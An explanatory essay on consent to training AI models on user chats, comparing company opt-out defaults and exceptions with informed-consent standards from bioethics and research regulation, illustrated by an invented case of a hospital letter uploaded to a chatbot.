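# Meaningful consent for training AI models on user conversations

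## How does a conversation become training data, and what is consent?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write by predicting one small piece of text after another. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that its behaviour depends on. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI names three sources of training material: the public internet, data from partner organisations, and whatever its users, human trainers and researchers supply, which includes conversations with the chatbot. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that every major provider now trains on consumers' chats by default. Under this opt-out default, the company may use a chat unless the user acts to stop it. For accounts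 that an organisation holds under contract, the company usually may not use chats unless the organisation opts in.

Defenders of training on user conversations can say the user was free to refuse. Whether that amounts to permission depends on what the company does with a chat and what giving permission involves.

### From the server to the training set

In this invented example, a woman's mother has just learned that she has bowel cancer. The daughter photographs the hospital letter, uploads it to a chatbot through her free personal account, and asks what the staging code means and whether her mother will need chemotherapy. The reply is long and general. She asks again ("no, I mean what does it say about *her*"), gets a clearer answer and closes the app. She has never opened the settings page.

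The company's servers now hold the whole exchange, including the photograph. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists prompts, files, photos, generated replies, the model's "thinking steps", user feedback and device details among the data Google collects. The material OpenAI may use to improve its models includes prompts, replies, images and files. Anthropic includes the entire conversation, according to *Is my data used for model training?*, but excludes raw documents that Claude fetches from a connected service such as Google Drive, unless the user copies the text into the chat. The daughter attached her photograph by hand, so this exception would not cover it.

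The company excludes chats it has promised not to use, such as those from users who have switched training off. The daughter's chat stays in. The company then de-identifies the remaining chats, which means removing names and other identifying details and cutting the link to the user's account. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it separates chats from the user's ID before using them, and Google does the same before outside contractors see them. But cutting the link doesn't remove names from the text itself, such as the mother's name at the top of the letter.

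So companies also filter the text itself. In an overview of its privacy measures, OpenAI (2025) describes software that finds and masks personal information in training data. The version it has released labels eight kinds of text: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Run on the hospital letter, such a filter should catch the mother's name, home address and date of birth, but it has no category for a diagnosis. A setting that catches more names will also mask more harmless words. Anthropic describes its filtering more broadly, as covering "sensitive data", yet in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* it still advises users to think before sharing health records. According to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred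 AI, only some companies say that they de-identify chats before training.

De-identifying the daughter's chat protects her privacy, but it also means she can no longer delete that copy. OpenAI removes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account.

People then read some of the chats. Google sends "a subset" to reviewers, who judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones. OpenAI sends selected portions to outside firms for annotation. In the invented case, a stranger might read the masked letter, decide that the chatbot sounded too sure about chemotherapy, and write a more careful answer. The chat, the assessment and the new answer together make a training example.

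### What the company can do with it

The simplest way to train a model on a conversation is to have it imitate the text. Training software gives the model the start of a passage, the model predicts the next word, and the software adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. OpenAI's example is a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a model completes almost at random early in training and sensibly later on. In the daughter's chat, the text to imitate would be the reviewer's improved answer, and the model would become slightly more likely to answer the next worried relative in the same way. OpenAI says that the model keeps no copies of the sentences it learns from, but it also trains its models not to repeat training data, which suggests that repetition sometimes happens.

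Chats can also serve as evidence of what people like. A reward model is a second model that learns to predict which replies people prefer. Its scores are then used to train the chatbot, which sometimes makes the chatbot more flattering. These preferences usually come from human reviewers who, as Anthropic describes it, evaluate several answers the model has written to one prompt. OpenAI also takes in feedback from users whose settings allow it. A user can give feedback with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the daughter gave some without using either. Her "no, I mean" is an implicit feedback signal, evidence that the first reply wasn't what she wanted.

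The value of such signals is unsettled. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for them in two collections of chat logs. On short test questions, a model learned more from the content of a user's reaction, such as wanting clarification, than from knowing only whether the user was pleased, but this advantage did not hold on longer and more complex questions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method learns directly from real conversations, using a person's long-term chat history and passing remarks, and the paper reports clear gains over strong alternatives when measured user by user. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also learns from follow-up messages. Its training signal drops close to zero when the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, so a change of subject is not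 treated as a complaint. These are research methods and don't establish that any particular company trains this way, but they do show that a chat can be useful for training when nobody has rated it.

Developers can also use chats to train safety classifiers, separate models that sort messages into harmful and harmless. Suppose the daughter had asked how much morphine is too much. A classifier might flag the question, a reviewer who read the whole chat would mark it harmless, and the corrected example would train the classifier not to flag such questions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists fewer such false alarms as one reason for users to share their chats. Anthropic may train its safety models on flagged conversations even when the user has declined general training.

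The same chat can be used in more than one of these ways. Anthropic says it may use training material at several stages and again for newer versions of its models. The daughter's permission would therefore have to cover several purposes and models that nobody has built yet.

### Training and memory

If the daughter comes back two weeks later for recipes and ChatGPT suggests soft food for someone in chemotherapy, it is using the memory feature that OpenAI describes in *Memory in ChatGPT*. The software picks out relevant details from her past chats and saved notes and gives them to the model along with her new question. This doesn't change the model's weights or anyone else's chats. She can view a summary of what the system has stored, and correct or delete it. (This example assumes that she asked ChatGPT to save the health details, since OpenAI says in *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* that it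 trains ChatGPT not to do so on its own initiative.) Training, by contrast, changes the model for everyone and leaves nothing in her account for her to inspect.

OpenAI may use remembered information to train its models if the training setting is on. That setting is in a different menu from the memory controls, so turning Memory off does not turn training off.

Google also relies on different legal grounds for the two in the European Union and the United Kingdom. For Memory, which affects only the user, it relies on that user's consent. For using chats to improve its models, which affects other people too, it relies mostly on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent.

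### What makes a permission valid

Much of modern bioethics builds on or argues against the account of consent in Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986). They start from five elements they found to be widely accepted: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and, finally, the act of consenting.

In the daughter's case, these would mean roughly the following. Somebody tells her that the company may train on the chat and the letter, and that a reviewer may read both. She understands this, and does not take "improve the model" to mean that the chatbot will get to know her better. She can refuse without pressure. She is able to make this kind of decision at this moment. This is narrower than being a capable adult, because Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as the ability to do a particular task at a particular time. Competence determines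 whom to ask for consent. Finally, she does something that gives permission.

Faden and Beauchamp don't use the list as a definition. A doctor who needs an operation can give well-informed consent to it even if nobody has explained anything to her, so disclosure can't be essential. They think the list reflects concerns in medicine and malpractice law about what professionals must do. Their own definition focuses on the person who consents. She must substantially understand what is at stake and intentionally authorise someone to go ahead, without others substantially controlling her. They say "substantially" because they reject the idea that real consent is an ideal nobody reaches.

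Authorising something takes more than agreeing to it. The person must knowingly and intentionally give someone else the right to do it, and take on some responsibility for what follows. She can authorise one carefully described procedure, or give broader permission within general guidelines, so a permission to train on chats would not fail merely for being broad. But she can hand over only a right that she has, and the diagnosis in the letter is her mother's, whom nobody has asked.

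Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from consent in an institutional sense, which exists whenever somebody has followed the rules in force. Either kind can occur without the other. They imagine a well-informed nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. Likewise, the position of a switch in a user's settings could satisfy a rule even if the user has authorised nothing.

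Faden and Beauchamp also offer a way to compare sets of rules. Other things being equal, the better set produces more real authorisations, wrongly rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer false ones. An opt-out default risks counting people who authorised nothing. An opt-in rule, which allows training only after the user acts to permit it, should accept fewer false authorisations but may also collect fewer real ones, because some willing people never get round to opting in. Faden and Beauchamp allow rules to depart from the ideal for the sake of cost or welfare, but put the burden of proof on whoever defends the departure.

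Some philosophers think this account requires too much of the person consenting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports their view that consent is valid once the party seeking it has given the person a fair opportunity to understand, even if the person neglects to take it. On that view, a clear notice that the daughter never read could do much to make her consent valid. But their examples are patients and research volunteers who did say yes to something.

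Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research because that is what it has historically meant, though they grant that one could broaden the concept to any substantially autonomous authorisation. The broadening looks reasonable, because the philosopher A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), reaches very similar conditions for consent in general: the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent and act voluntarily. Simmons adds that what the person consents to must be acceptable, so nobody can consent to becoming a slave.

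### Notice, acquiescence and silence

A company gives notice by publishing a page or showing a banner, which informs the user, or at least gives her the chance to learn more. She has not yet given the company permission. Faden and Beauchamp complain that American law defined informed consent almost entirely by disclosure, and they quote Jay Katz, a critic of that doctrine, who held that the courts had imposed a mere duty to warn.

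A user who acquiesces is involved, but only by going along. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a patient, John, who accepts a treatment because the doctor has ordered it. He submits as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, without exercising any authority of his own. A user who taps "Accept" because a pop-up is blocking an answer about her mother's cancer may be in John's position.

Failure to object is harder to classify, because silence is sometimes consent. A patient who holds still when a nurse approaches with a syringe has tacitly agreed, because by convention silence means agreement in that situation. Simmons counts an omission as consent only if it is a morally significant choice, made in a clear situation and without coercion. Some authors discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy go further and call it fraudulent to presume consent where no such convention exists.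 By contrast, the encyclopedia cites Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler for the view that a default leaves people in control as long as opting out is easy.

A company might argue instead that most users would agree if it asked them. Doctors reason this way about an unconscious patient, and Simmons accepts that as a genuine appeal to consent because the patient cannot answer. Otherwise, he thinks, what people would have said if pressed can show that an arrangement is acceptable, but not that anyone consented to it. The daughter was awake and typing, so the company could have asked her. There may still be a good case for training on her chat without her consent, for instance because it would benefit other patients' families.

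The switch was on when the daughter opened her account and is still on, and the company uses that setting to decide whether it may train on the letter. The central question is whether leaving the switch on can count as authorisation, and what she would have to know and be free to do before it did.

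## What do AI companies do with chats today, and what does opting out cover?

The daughter's switch was on because the company had set it that way, and she would have found the same default at almost any large provider. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concluded that six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all appear to train on consumer chats by default. They hand-coded 28 documents, which included each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the sub-policies and help pages that the policy or the chatbot linked to. Most of their categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow when they serve Californians. They took a few from European law and added their own for practices that existing laws don't single out, such as training on chats.

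The word "appear" matters most for Amazon. Its written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the study's table lists its default as "Not Specified". The researchers based their conclusion on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot, where the company told users it might review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The researchers are also inconsistent about Google, reporting no clear way to opt out in the text but listing one in the table. Google did let users opt out, but only if they gave up their chat history, which may explain the inconsistency.

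A policy shows what a company has reserved the right to do, but nobody outside the company can tell from it how many chats end up in training. Companies mostly write that they "may" use chats, and King and colleagues assume that they do unless a document rules it out. That is a reasonable guess about companies that want more data.

Nine months later, Christakis compared five services, using documents and screens captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. He covered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, plus two that the Stanford researchers had not, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All five had the opt-out default. Christakis did not audit the companies' systems either, and where their documents were unclear or contradictory, he reported that as a finding.

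Most major chatbots still trained on user chats by default in September 2026, according to Barrett (2026) in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. King and colleagues note, however, that Apple does not train its AI on user data, and that Proton, which sells privacy-focused services, keeps no logs of what people type to its chatbot.

### Company by company

OpenAI and Anthropic explain their current rules on help pages, mainly Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. For the other four American companies, the details come mainly from King and colleagues and may have changed since May 2025.

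| Company and date | Default for consumer chats | How to opt out | Retention | Under-18s | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Training on | "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls, or the Privacy Portal | No fixed limit for saved chats; up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Accounts from 13; a parent may manage the setting on a linked teen account | No training unless the organisation opts in |
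| Anthropic, late 2026 | Training on unless the user declines at sign-up or later | "Help improve our AI models" under Privacy | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | No accounts | No training by default |
| Google, May 2025 | Training on | Turning off saved chat history | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36; three years for chats that reviewers have read | Training only if users aged 13 to 18 opt in | Usually no training |
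| Meta, May 2025 | Training on | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary | Accounts from 13, with no separate rule on training | Usually no training |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Training on | Opt-out available | Not indefinite | No training on signed-in under-18s | Usually no training |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Training on, judging by the notice in Nova | None specified | Indefinite | Unclear | Usually no training |

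"Usually" in the last column reflects a general pattern that King and colleagues report, with OpenAI as their example. They did not give a separate finding for each company.

The researchers also write that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but that count needs qualification. Google did so only when the teenager opted in. According to the study's text, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of thirteen and don't mention treating them differently, but the study's own table lists Amazon as refusing accounts to that age group. For Meta and OpenAI, the researchers infer that the companies train on teenagers' chats because neither mentions an exception. OpenAI has since said, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that a parent or guardian may manage the training setting on a teenager's linked account.

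Other findings are also out of date. In May 2025 only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal information from chats before training, but OpenAI and Anthropic now describe filters of their own. King and colleagues' table left it unclear whether OpenAI trained on uploaded documents and images, and OpenAI now lists both among the material it may use. Microsoft ruled out training on the contents of uploaded files, but said it might train on images after removing personal data and blurring faces. It therefore might have trained on the daughter's photograph of the hospital letter, but not on the same letter uploaded as a document.

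Microsoft and Meta also used consumer data other than chats. Microsoft named its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and users' interactions with advertisements as sources of training data. Meta named posts, photos and captions on its social networks, but not private messages. People who never used either company's chatbot could therefore still have supplied training data.

### Anthropic's change of policy

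Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt the opt-out default. Until September 2025, its policy allowed training on a consumer's chats only if the user had explicitly opted in or sent the chat as feedback, or if the chat had been flagged for safety review. On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, its programming tool, when used through those accounts. New users would choose a setting at sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up and have to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, gave that deadline as 28 September. Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October, so the company seems to have extended it. The new terms did not cover older chats unless the user resumed them.

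Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), of Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* notes that the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. Both descriptions are partly right. Existing users had to respond to the question, which is more than ChatGPT requires of someone who never opens the settings menu. But the pop-up had training switched on by default, so a user could accept the new terms and allow training without deciding whether to allow it.

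The company's main reasons were that chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms, and would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning. Wheeler adds that the policy cites a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI benefits society. King and colleagues suggest a commercial motive for the industry as a whole: developers say they have already taken as much English text from the web as they can, which makes their own customers' conversations more valuable.

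The safety reason supports the new default less than it first seems to, because false alarms are chats that the safety system has flagged, and Anthropic can already train its safety models on those without the user's permission. The wider permission adds unflagged chats, which could help the company find harmful conversations that its system missed and give it more examples of ordinary ones.

The second reason, better skills, does need the wider permission, but it is just as good a reason to ask people to opt in. To justify turning training on by default, Anthropic would have to show that opt-in supplied too few chats, or chats from too narrow a group of users. That may well be true, since most people leave settings alone. But if so, the extra chats come largely from users who never changed the setting, and their permission is the most in doubt.

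### What the switch does not cover

Suppose the daughter finds the setting the day after she uploads the letter, and turns it off.

If she used ChatGPT, she opted out a day too late. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about earlier ones. Turning off the setting doesn't delete anything either, so she would also have to delete the chat before OpenAI de-identifies it.

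When a user turns training off, Anthropic promises to exclude chats it has already stored, as well as new ones, from future training runs. It does not remove them from runs that have begun or from finished models. Anthropic also says it will not use deleted conversations for future training, and its *How long do you store my data?* gives a 30-day limit for clearing deleted chats from its back-end storage.

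A dispute among mathematicians in September 2026 showed why the timing of an opt-out matters. OpenAI had published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also been working on. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said it had not looked at either mathematician's user data while pursuing the proof. It said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. If a company can't tell whether a person's chats contributed to a model, opting out afterwards doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

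Opting out also may not cover chats that a user rates. If the daughter has opted out and then taps the thumbs-down under an unhelpful reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, which could include the photograph. When a user taps either thumb, Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. It first separates the chat from the user's ID, and it does not combine the chat with the user's other conversations. Christakis found at least two services where one such click overrides the opt-out without telling the user.

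OpenAI's defence is that users choose whether to give feedback. They do, but the daughter chose only to complain about one answer. Under Faden and Beauchamp's account, she would authorise training on the rest only if she knew that the tap had that effect and intended it to. She could easily not know, even after reading OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI publishes two versions under the same title and only the one in its help centre mentions feedback. In the version among its policies, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, OpenAI simply promises that new conversations will stay out of training once the user opts out.

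Anthropic's exception for flagged chats lets it use them to train its safety models, enforce its rules or "advance our safety research", and the last of these could cover a great deal. There is a decent argument for such an exception, because without it people who misuse a chatbot could withdraw the evidence by opting out. But it also covers chats that the classifiers flag by mistake, and these can be kept for a long time. Anthropic's rules for organisations allow it to keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. Christakis found seven-year retention of safety scores among consumer chatbots as well.

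OpenAI makes an exception for some sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, which support more sensitive work, including cybersecurity. During a Daybreak session on a personal account, the company may train on the user's content even with the switch off, which it says helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's ordinary chats still follow the switch. This exception seems easier to defend than the feedback rule if OpenAI explains the condition clearly when people join, because they are then choosing a special service on stated terms.

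Other gaps arise because OpenAI has several separate settings. Codex, its programming agent, has one called "Include environments", which controls whether the company may train on additional material from the workspaces where Codex runs. Opting out in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, a web page for privacy requests, does not change it. Voice mode also has its own control. In March 2026, opting out through the portal covered Sora, the company's video generator, but opting out in ChatGPT's settings did not. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, the browser stores the choice, so it does not carry over to other devices.

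OpenAI's main switch, "Improve the model for everyone", doesn't turn off the other controls, and users have to find those themselves. A programmer who turned it off could reasonably believe that this covered everything. Separate controls are still useful, since a person may be happy to share questions about recipes but not an employer's code.

### What refusing costs

Some companies attach other consequences to the training choice, and Google's is the most burdensome for people who refuse. Users who keep their Gemini chats out of training can't save them, so the daughter could no longer return to the chatbot's explanation before her mother's next appointment. ChatGPT users can turn off training and still keep their history.

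If a user allows Anthropic to train on their chats, the company may also keep new and resumed chats for five years, compared with 30 days if the user declines. The longer storage is a disadvantage of agreeing, so it doesn't pressure anyone to say yes. Anthropic says it supports model development and safety work. But this combines two decisions that people might want to make separately. Someone might be glad to help improve Claude but not want their conversations stored for five years. That user can delete individual chats, but then loses them.

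A temporary chat avoids much of this for a single sensitive question. OpenAI does not train on these chats while they remain temporary, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves one, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training setting. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even when the user has otherwise allowed training. In 2025, Google stored its version of these chats for three days. These modes suit someone who knows before typing that a conversation will be private. The daughter began with a question about a staging code, and might have realised only afterwards how much the letter contained.

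### Why organisations get a different default

If a nurse at the mother's hospital put the same letter into ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI would not train on it by default. It would do so only if the hospital had decided to share its content. The same rule covers OpenAI's Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts and its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. OpenAI tells API customers that they can turn on sharing for a single project or for the whole organisation. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise did not apply to Claude for Work, its government and education services, or its API.

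A company may still store conversations that it excludes from training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company normally deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days, and that some customers have negotiated for it to keep none. Since 9 June 2026, however, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for safety purposes on its Mythos-class models and any later models of similar ability. Customers with a no-retention agreement must turn retention on to use those models.

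Accounts get privacy by default when an organisation holds them under a business contract. King and colleagues describe the difference between consumers and organisations as a two-tiered system, in which paying customers get privacy by default and the public does not. But consumers who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, or for Claude Pro or Max, get the same default as people who pay nothing.

OpenAI trains on the daughter's chats unless she opts out, but on a hospital's only if it opts in, even though her letter is just as sensitive in her account as in the hospital's. There are understandable reasons to be more cautious with organisations. A hospital has duties to its patients, a manufacturer has trade secrets, and either may have lawyers who read the terms and may switch providers if they dislike them. A company could argue that consumers provide their chats in exchange for a free service, but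 that argument is weak because paying subscribers are also opted in by default.

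## What does informed consent require in medicine and medical research?

If the mother's hospital wanted to use her letter for anything beyond her own care, it would have to follow rules that long predate chatbots. Medicine has one set of rules for treating a patient and another for doing research on her. A doctor treats a patient to help her, while a researcher is mainly trying to learn something that will help other people, so a patient has more reason to ask what she is agreeing to when she joins a study. Training on chats resembles research in this respect, because the daughter gets her answer whether or not the company trains on the conversation, and most of the benefit of training goes to later users and the company.

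### Consent to treatment

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist, had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that the operation causes paralysis in about one case in a hundred. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. His lawsuit led to the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), one of the best-known American rulings on what a doctor must tell a patient.

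Most American courts that recognised a duty to disclose measured it by what doctors customarily told their patients. The judges rejected that test because it let the profession decide how much a patient had a right to know. They held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding. Both the likelihood and the severity of the harm count, so even a very small chance of serious disablement may matter. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment, but need not mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection.

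Spence said that mentioning the 1% risk might put patients off surgery they needed. The judges did not accept this as a reason for silence, but they allowed two exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold information that would harm the patient, such as by leaving her too distraught to decide rationally. They kept the second exception narrow because doctors could otherwise use it whenever they feared a refusal. Canterbury won only a new trial, and AORN's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78* reports that the second jury found against him.

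Some of this reasoning applies to chatbots. Under the *Canterbury* test, a company could not defend its notices by pointing out that competitors disclose no more, or that better-informed users might refuse. A reasonable person in the daughter's position would probably want to know that a stranger may read the letter and that she may be unable to withdraw it later. However, the judges based the duty to disclose partly on the patient's near-total dependence on the doctor for information, and the daughter can at least read the company's help pages. She also doesn't face a risk as serious as paralysis, as the patient did.

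### Consent to research

The best-known early standard for research is the Nuremberg Code, a set of ten principles for experiments on people. American judges at Nuremberg included it in their 1947 judgment convicting doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, followed with the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, which let a guardian consent for someone who could not. The web introduction to the WMA's *Declaration of Taipei*, a later text on health databases, describes Helsinki as the first international research guidelines to require informed consent. That is true only if the Nuremberg Code, as part of a court judgment, does not count as guidelines.

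The Belmont Report, written by a US national commission and published in 1979, bases such rules on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The requirement for consent comes from respect for persons. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks in proportion to benefits, so a volunteer's agreement doesn't make a needlessly dangerous study acceptable. Justice requires them to distribute the burdens of research fairly.

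The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, relies on Belmont for its ethical principles. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) applies the rule to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A company training a model with its own money would usually fall outside it, so the comparison here is ethical rather than legal. An institutional review board must approve any study covered by the rule that doesn't qualify for an exemption. The board needs at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution, and members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review.

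The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires investigators to give people the information that a reasonable person would want, in language they can understand, and a chance to discuss it. The presentation must begin with the key information most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part, and it must do more than list isolated facts.

The investigator must then explain:

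- the purpose of the research, how long the person will take part and what will happen
- foreseeable risks, and likely benefits to the person or to others
- any alternatives that might be better for the person
- how far the records will stay confidential
- whom to contact with questions or about an injury
- whether researchers might remove the identifiers and reuse the information without asking again

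People must also be told that taking part is voluntary, that they may stop at any time, and that they will not lose any benefit they are otherwise entitled to if they refuse or stop. They normally sign a form, on paper or electronically. The form must not include language that waives their legal rights or releases anyone from liability for negligence.

The rule's definition of a human subject also complicates consent for chatbot data, because it can include people whom users write about. It covers any living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, whoever supplied it, and the regulation gives a medical record as an example of private information. If a federally funded researcher collected the daughter's chat with the letter unmasked, the mother would be a subject too, and the researcher would need her own consent or a recognised exception. The daughter could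 consent for her only as her legal representative.

### When medicine asks for less

Researchers often use medical records and stored samples without asking for consent to each study. Under one exemption in the Common Rule, they don't need consent if they record the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, don't contact the people, and don't try to re-identify them. A company could cite this exemption as a precedent for training on de-identified chats, and it is probably the best one medicine offers. But the company would have to remove more than names. A masked letter might still describe a rare complication at a small hospital, and the daughter's questions might add enough detail to identify the patient.

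For material that still identifies people, researchers can ask for broad consent, a single permission for a described range of future studies. A hospital might ask a patient to let it store her tumour sample for cancer research. The hospital must describe the research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the kinds of studies that follow. It must also tell her what information researchers may use, what kinds of institutions may receive it and how long they may keep it, which can be indefinitely. Unless the hospital plans to tell her about particular studies, it must warn her that she won't hear about them and might have refused some.

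Permission to "improve the model for everyone" is therefore not too broad in principle, but that wording alone would not meet the standard, because the daughter would not learn from it that a contractor may read her chat or that the company may use it in models it has not yet designed.

If someone refuses broad consent, a review board may not later waive consent for the same identifiable material. AI companies treat refusals as less final, since a rating or a safety flag can make a chat available for training despite an opt-out.

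Other designs give people more control. With tiered consent, a patient chooses among categories, and might allow cancer research but not commercial use. With dynamic consent, researchers tell people about new uses as they arise and let them change their permissions. People then don't have to decide years before the uses are known, but the system works only if they keep reading the messages. It also requires researchers to keep some link between each person and their data. AI companies cut that link to protect privacy, so they would have to give up some of that protection to offer dynamic consent.

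The most detailed international standard for this kind of reuse is the WMA's *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016). A biobank is a collection of biological samples and associated data. The declaration is not law. The WMA addresses it mainly to physicians but encourages others to adopt it. According to Espí (2025), in *Ethics in Data-driven Research*, the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki was the first to refer to the Declaration of Taipei, which it did when discussing the reuse of research data and samples.

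When a database will have many uses that nobody can list in advance, the declaration treats consent as valid only if people have been told the database's purpose, its risks, the rules for access, how it is governed and any commercial use. They must also be told that once the custodians make their data non-identifiable, they may be unable to find out what happens to it or withdraw it. Once OpenAI has de-identified the daughter's chat, she may be unable to do either, and under the declaration somebody would have had to tell her so beforehand.

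People may change or withdraw their consent at any time, though this affects only future use. An independent ethics committee must approve the database and check whether the original consent is sufficient for each planned use. The declaration permits a waiver of consent only in response to a serious and immediate threat to the population's health. However, it accepts other procedures if a democratically adopted national law authorises them, with strict rules on data protection.

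Some health systems rely on laws of this kind to use records unless the patient objects. Since 2018, patients in England have been able to opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, with some exceptions. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will give people a similar right to opt out of secondary uses, which include training algorithms for health care. The WMA (2026) is now revising its declaration, and for a September meeting on the revision it asked speakers how the Nordic countries justify their extensive use of health data and whether the European plans conflict with the declaration.

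An AI company can fairly say that medicine sometimes uses an opt-out default, but the company chooses its own default and approves its own uses. In the European scheme, legislators chose the default and listed the permitted purposes, and a public body must issue a permit before a researcher gets access.

### Would a review board waive consent?

A review board can also waive consent for a study that meets five criteria. If a company asked a board to let it train on consumer chats without permission, any prediction of the board's decision would be uncertain. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research protections, reported that boards struggled to interpret the criteria in an earlier version of the rule.

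The risk would have to be minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. Whether training on conversations meets this standard is disputed. People give personal details to online services every day, and most chats about recipes are unlikely to hurt anyone. But the board would also have to consider the hospital letter, and it might hesitate to accept a loss of privacy merely because technology companies have made it common.

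The company would probably fail to show that it could not practicably do the research without a waiver, because it could ask every user for consent on screen. Anthropic relied mainly on opt-in until September 2025, and OpenAI still requires organisations to opt in. A company might reply that volunteers' chats would be too few or too unusual to be useful. That could be a good argument if the company had evidence for it, but wanting more data would not be enough.

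If the chats still identified people, the company would also have to show that it could not practicably use them without the identifying information. It could not show this for names and account details, since OpenAI and Anthropic both describe removing them before training. Whether it could show this for identifying details within a story would depend on what it wanted the model to learn. Removing the mother's age, illness and treatment might protect her, but could also remove what made the chat useful for training.

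The waiver must not adversely affect people's rights or welfare. Losing the choice to consent can't count as an adverse effect by itself, because every waiver takes away that choice and no study could meet the criterion. The board would have to look for a further harm, such as a breach of the mother's confidentiality, and people could reasonably disagree about how likely that is.

Finally, the company would have to give people further relevant information afterwards, "whenever appropriate". It could easily publish a general account of what it had learned from chats, but it would have difficulty telling the daughter whether her own chat had contributed, because it had separated the chat from her account. A lenient board might accept general notices, but a stricter one could find that the company had failed this criterion.

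The study must meet all five criteria, so failing the practicability criterion would be enough for a refusal. The company would do better to rely on the exemption for de-identified information, which applies even when asking for consent would be easy.

### The Facebook experiment

The closest precedent for treating terms of service as research consent is an experiment that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 users. Facebook's software hid some positive posts from certain users' news feeds and some negative posts from others'. Depending on the user, each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and hiding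 negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

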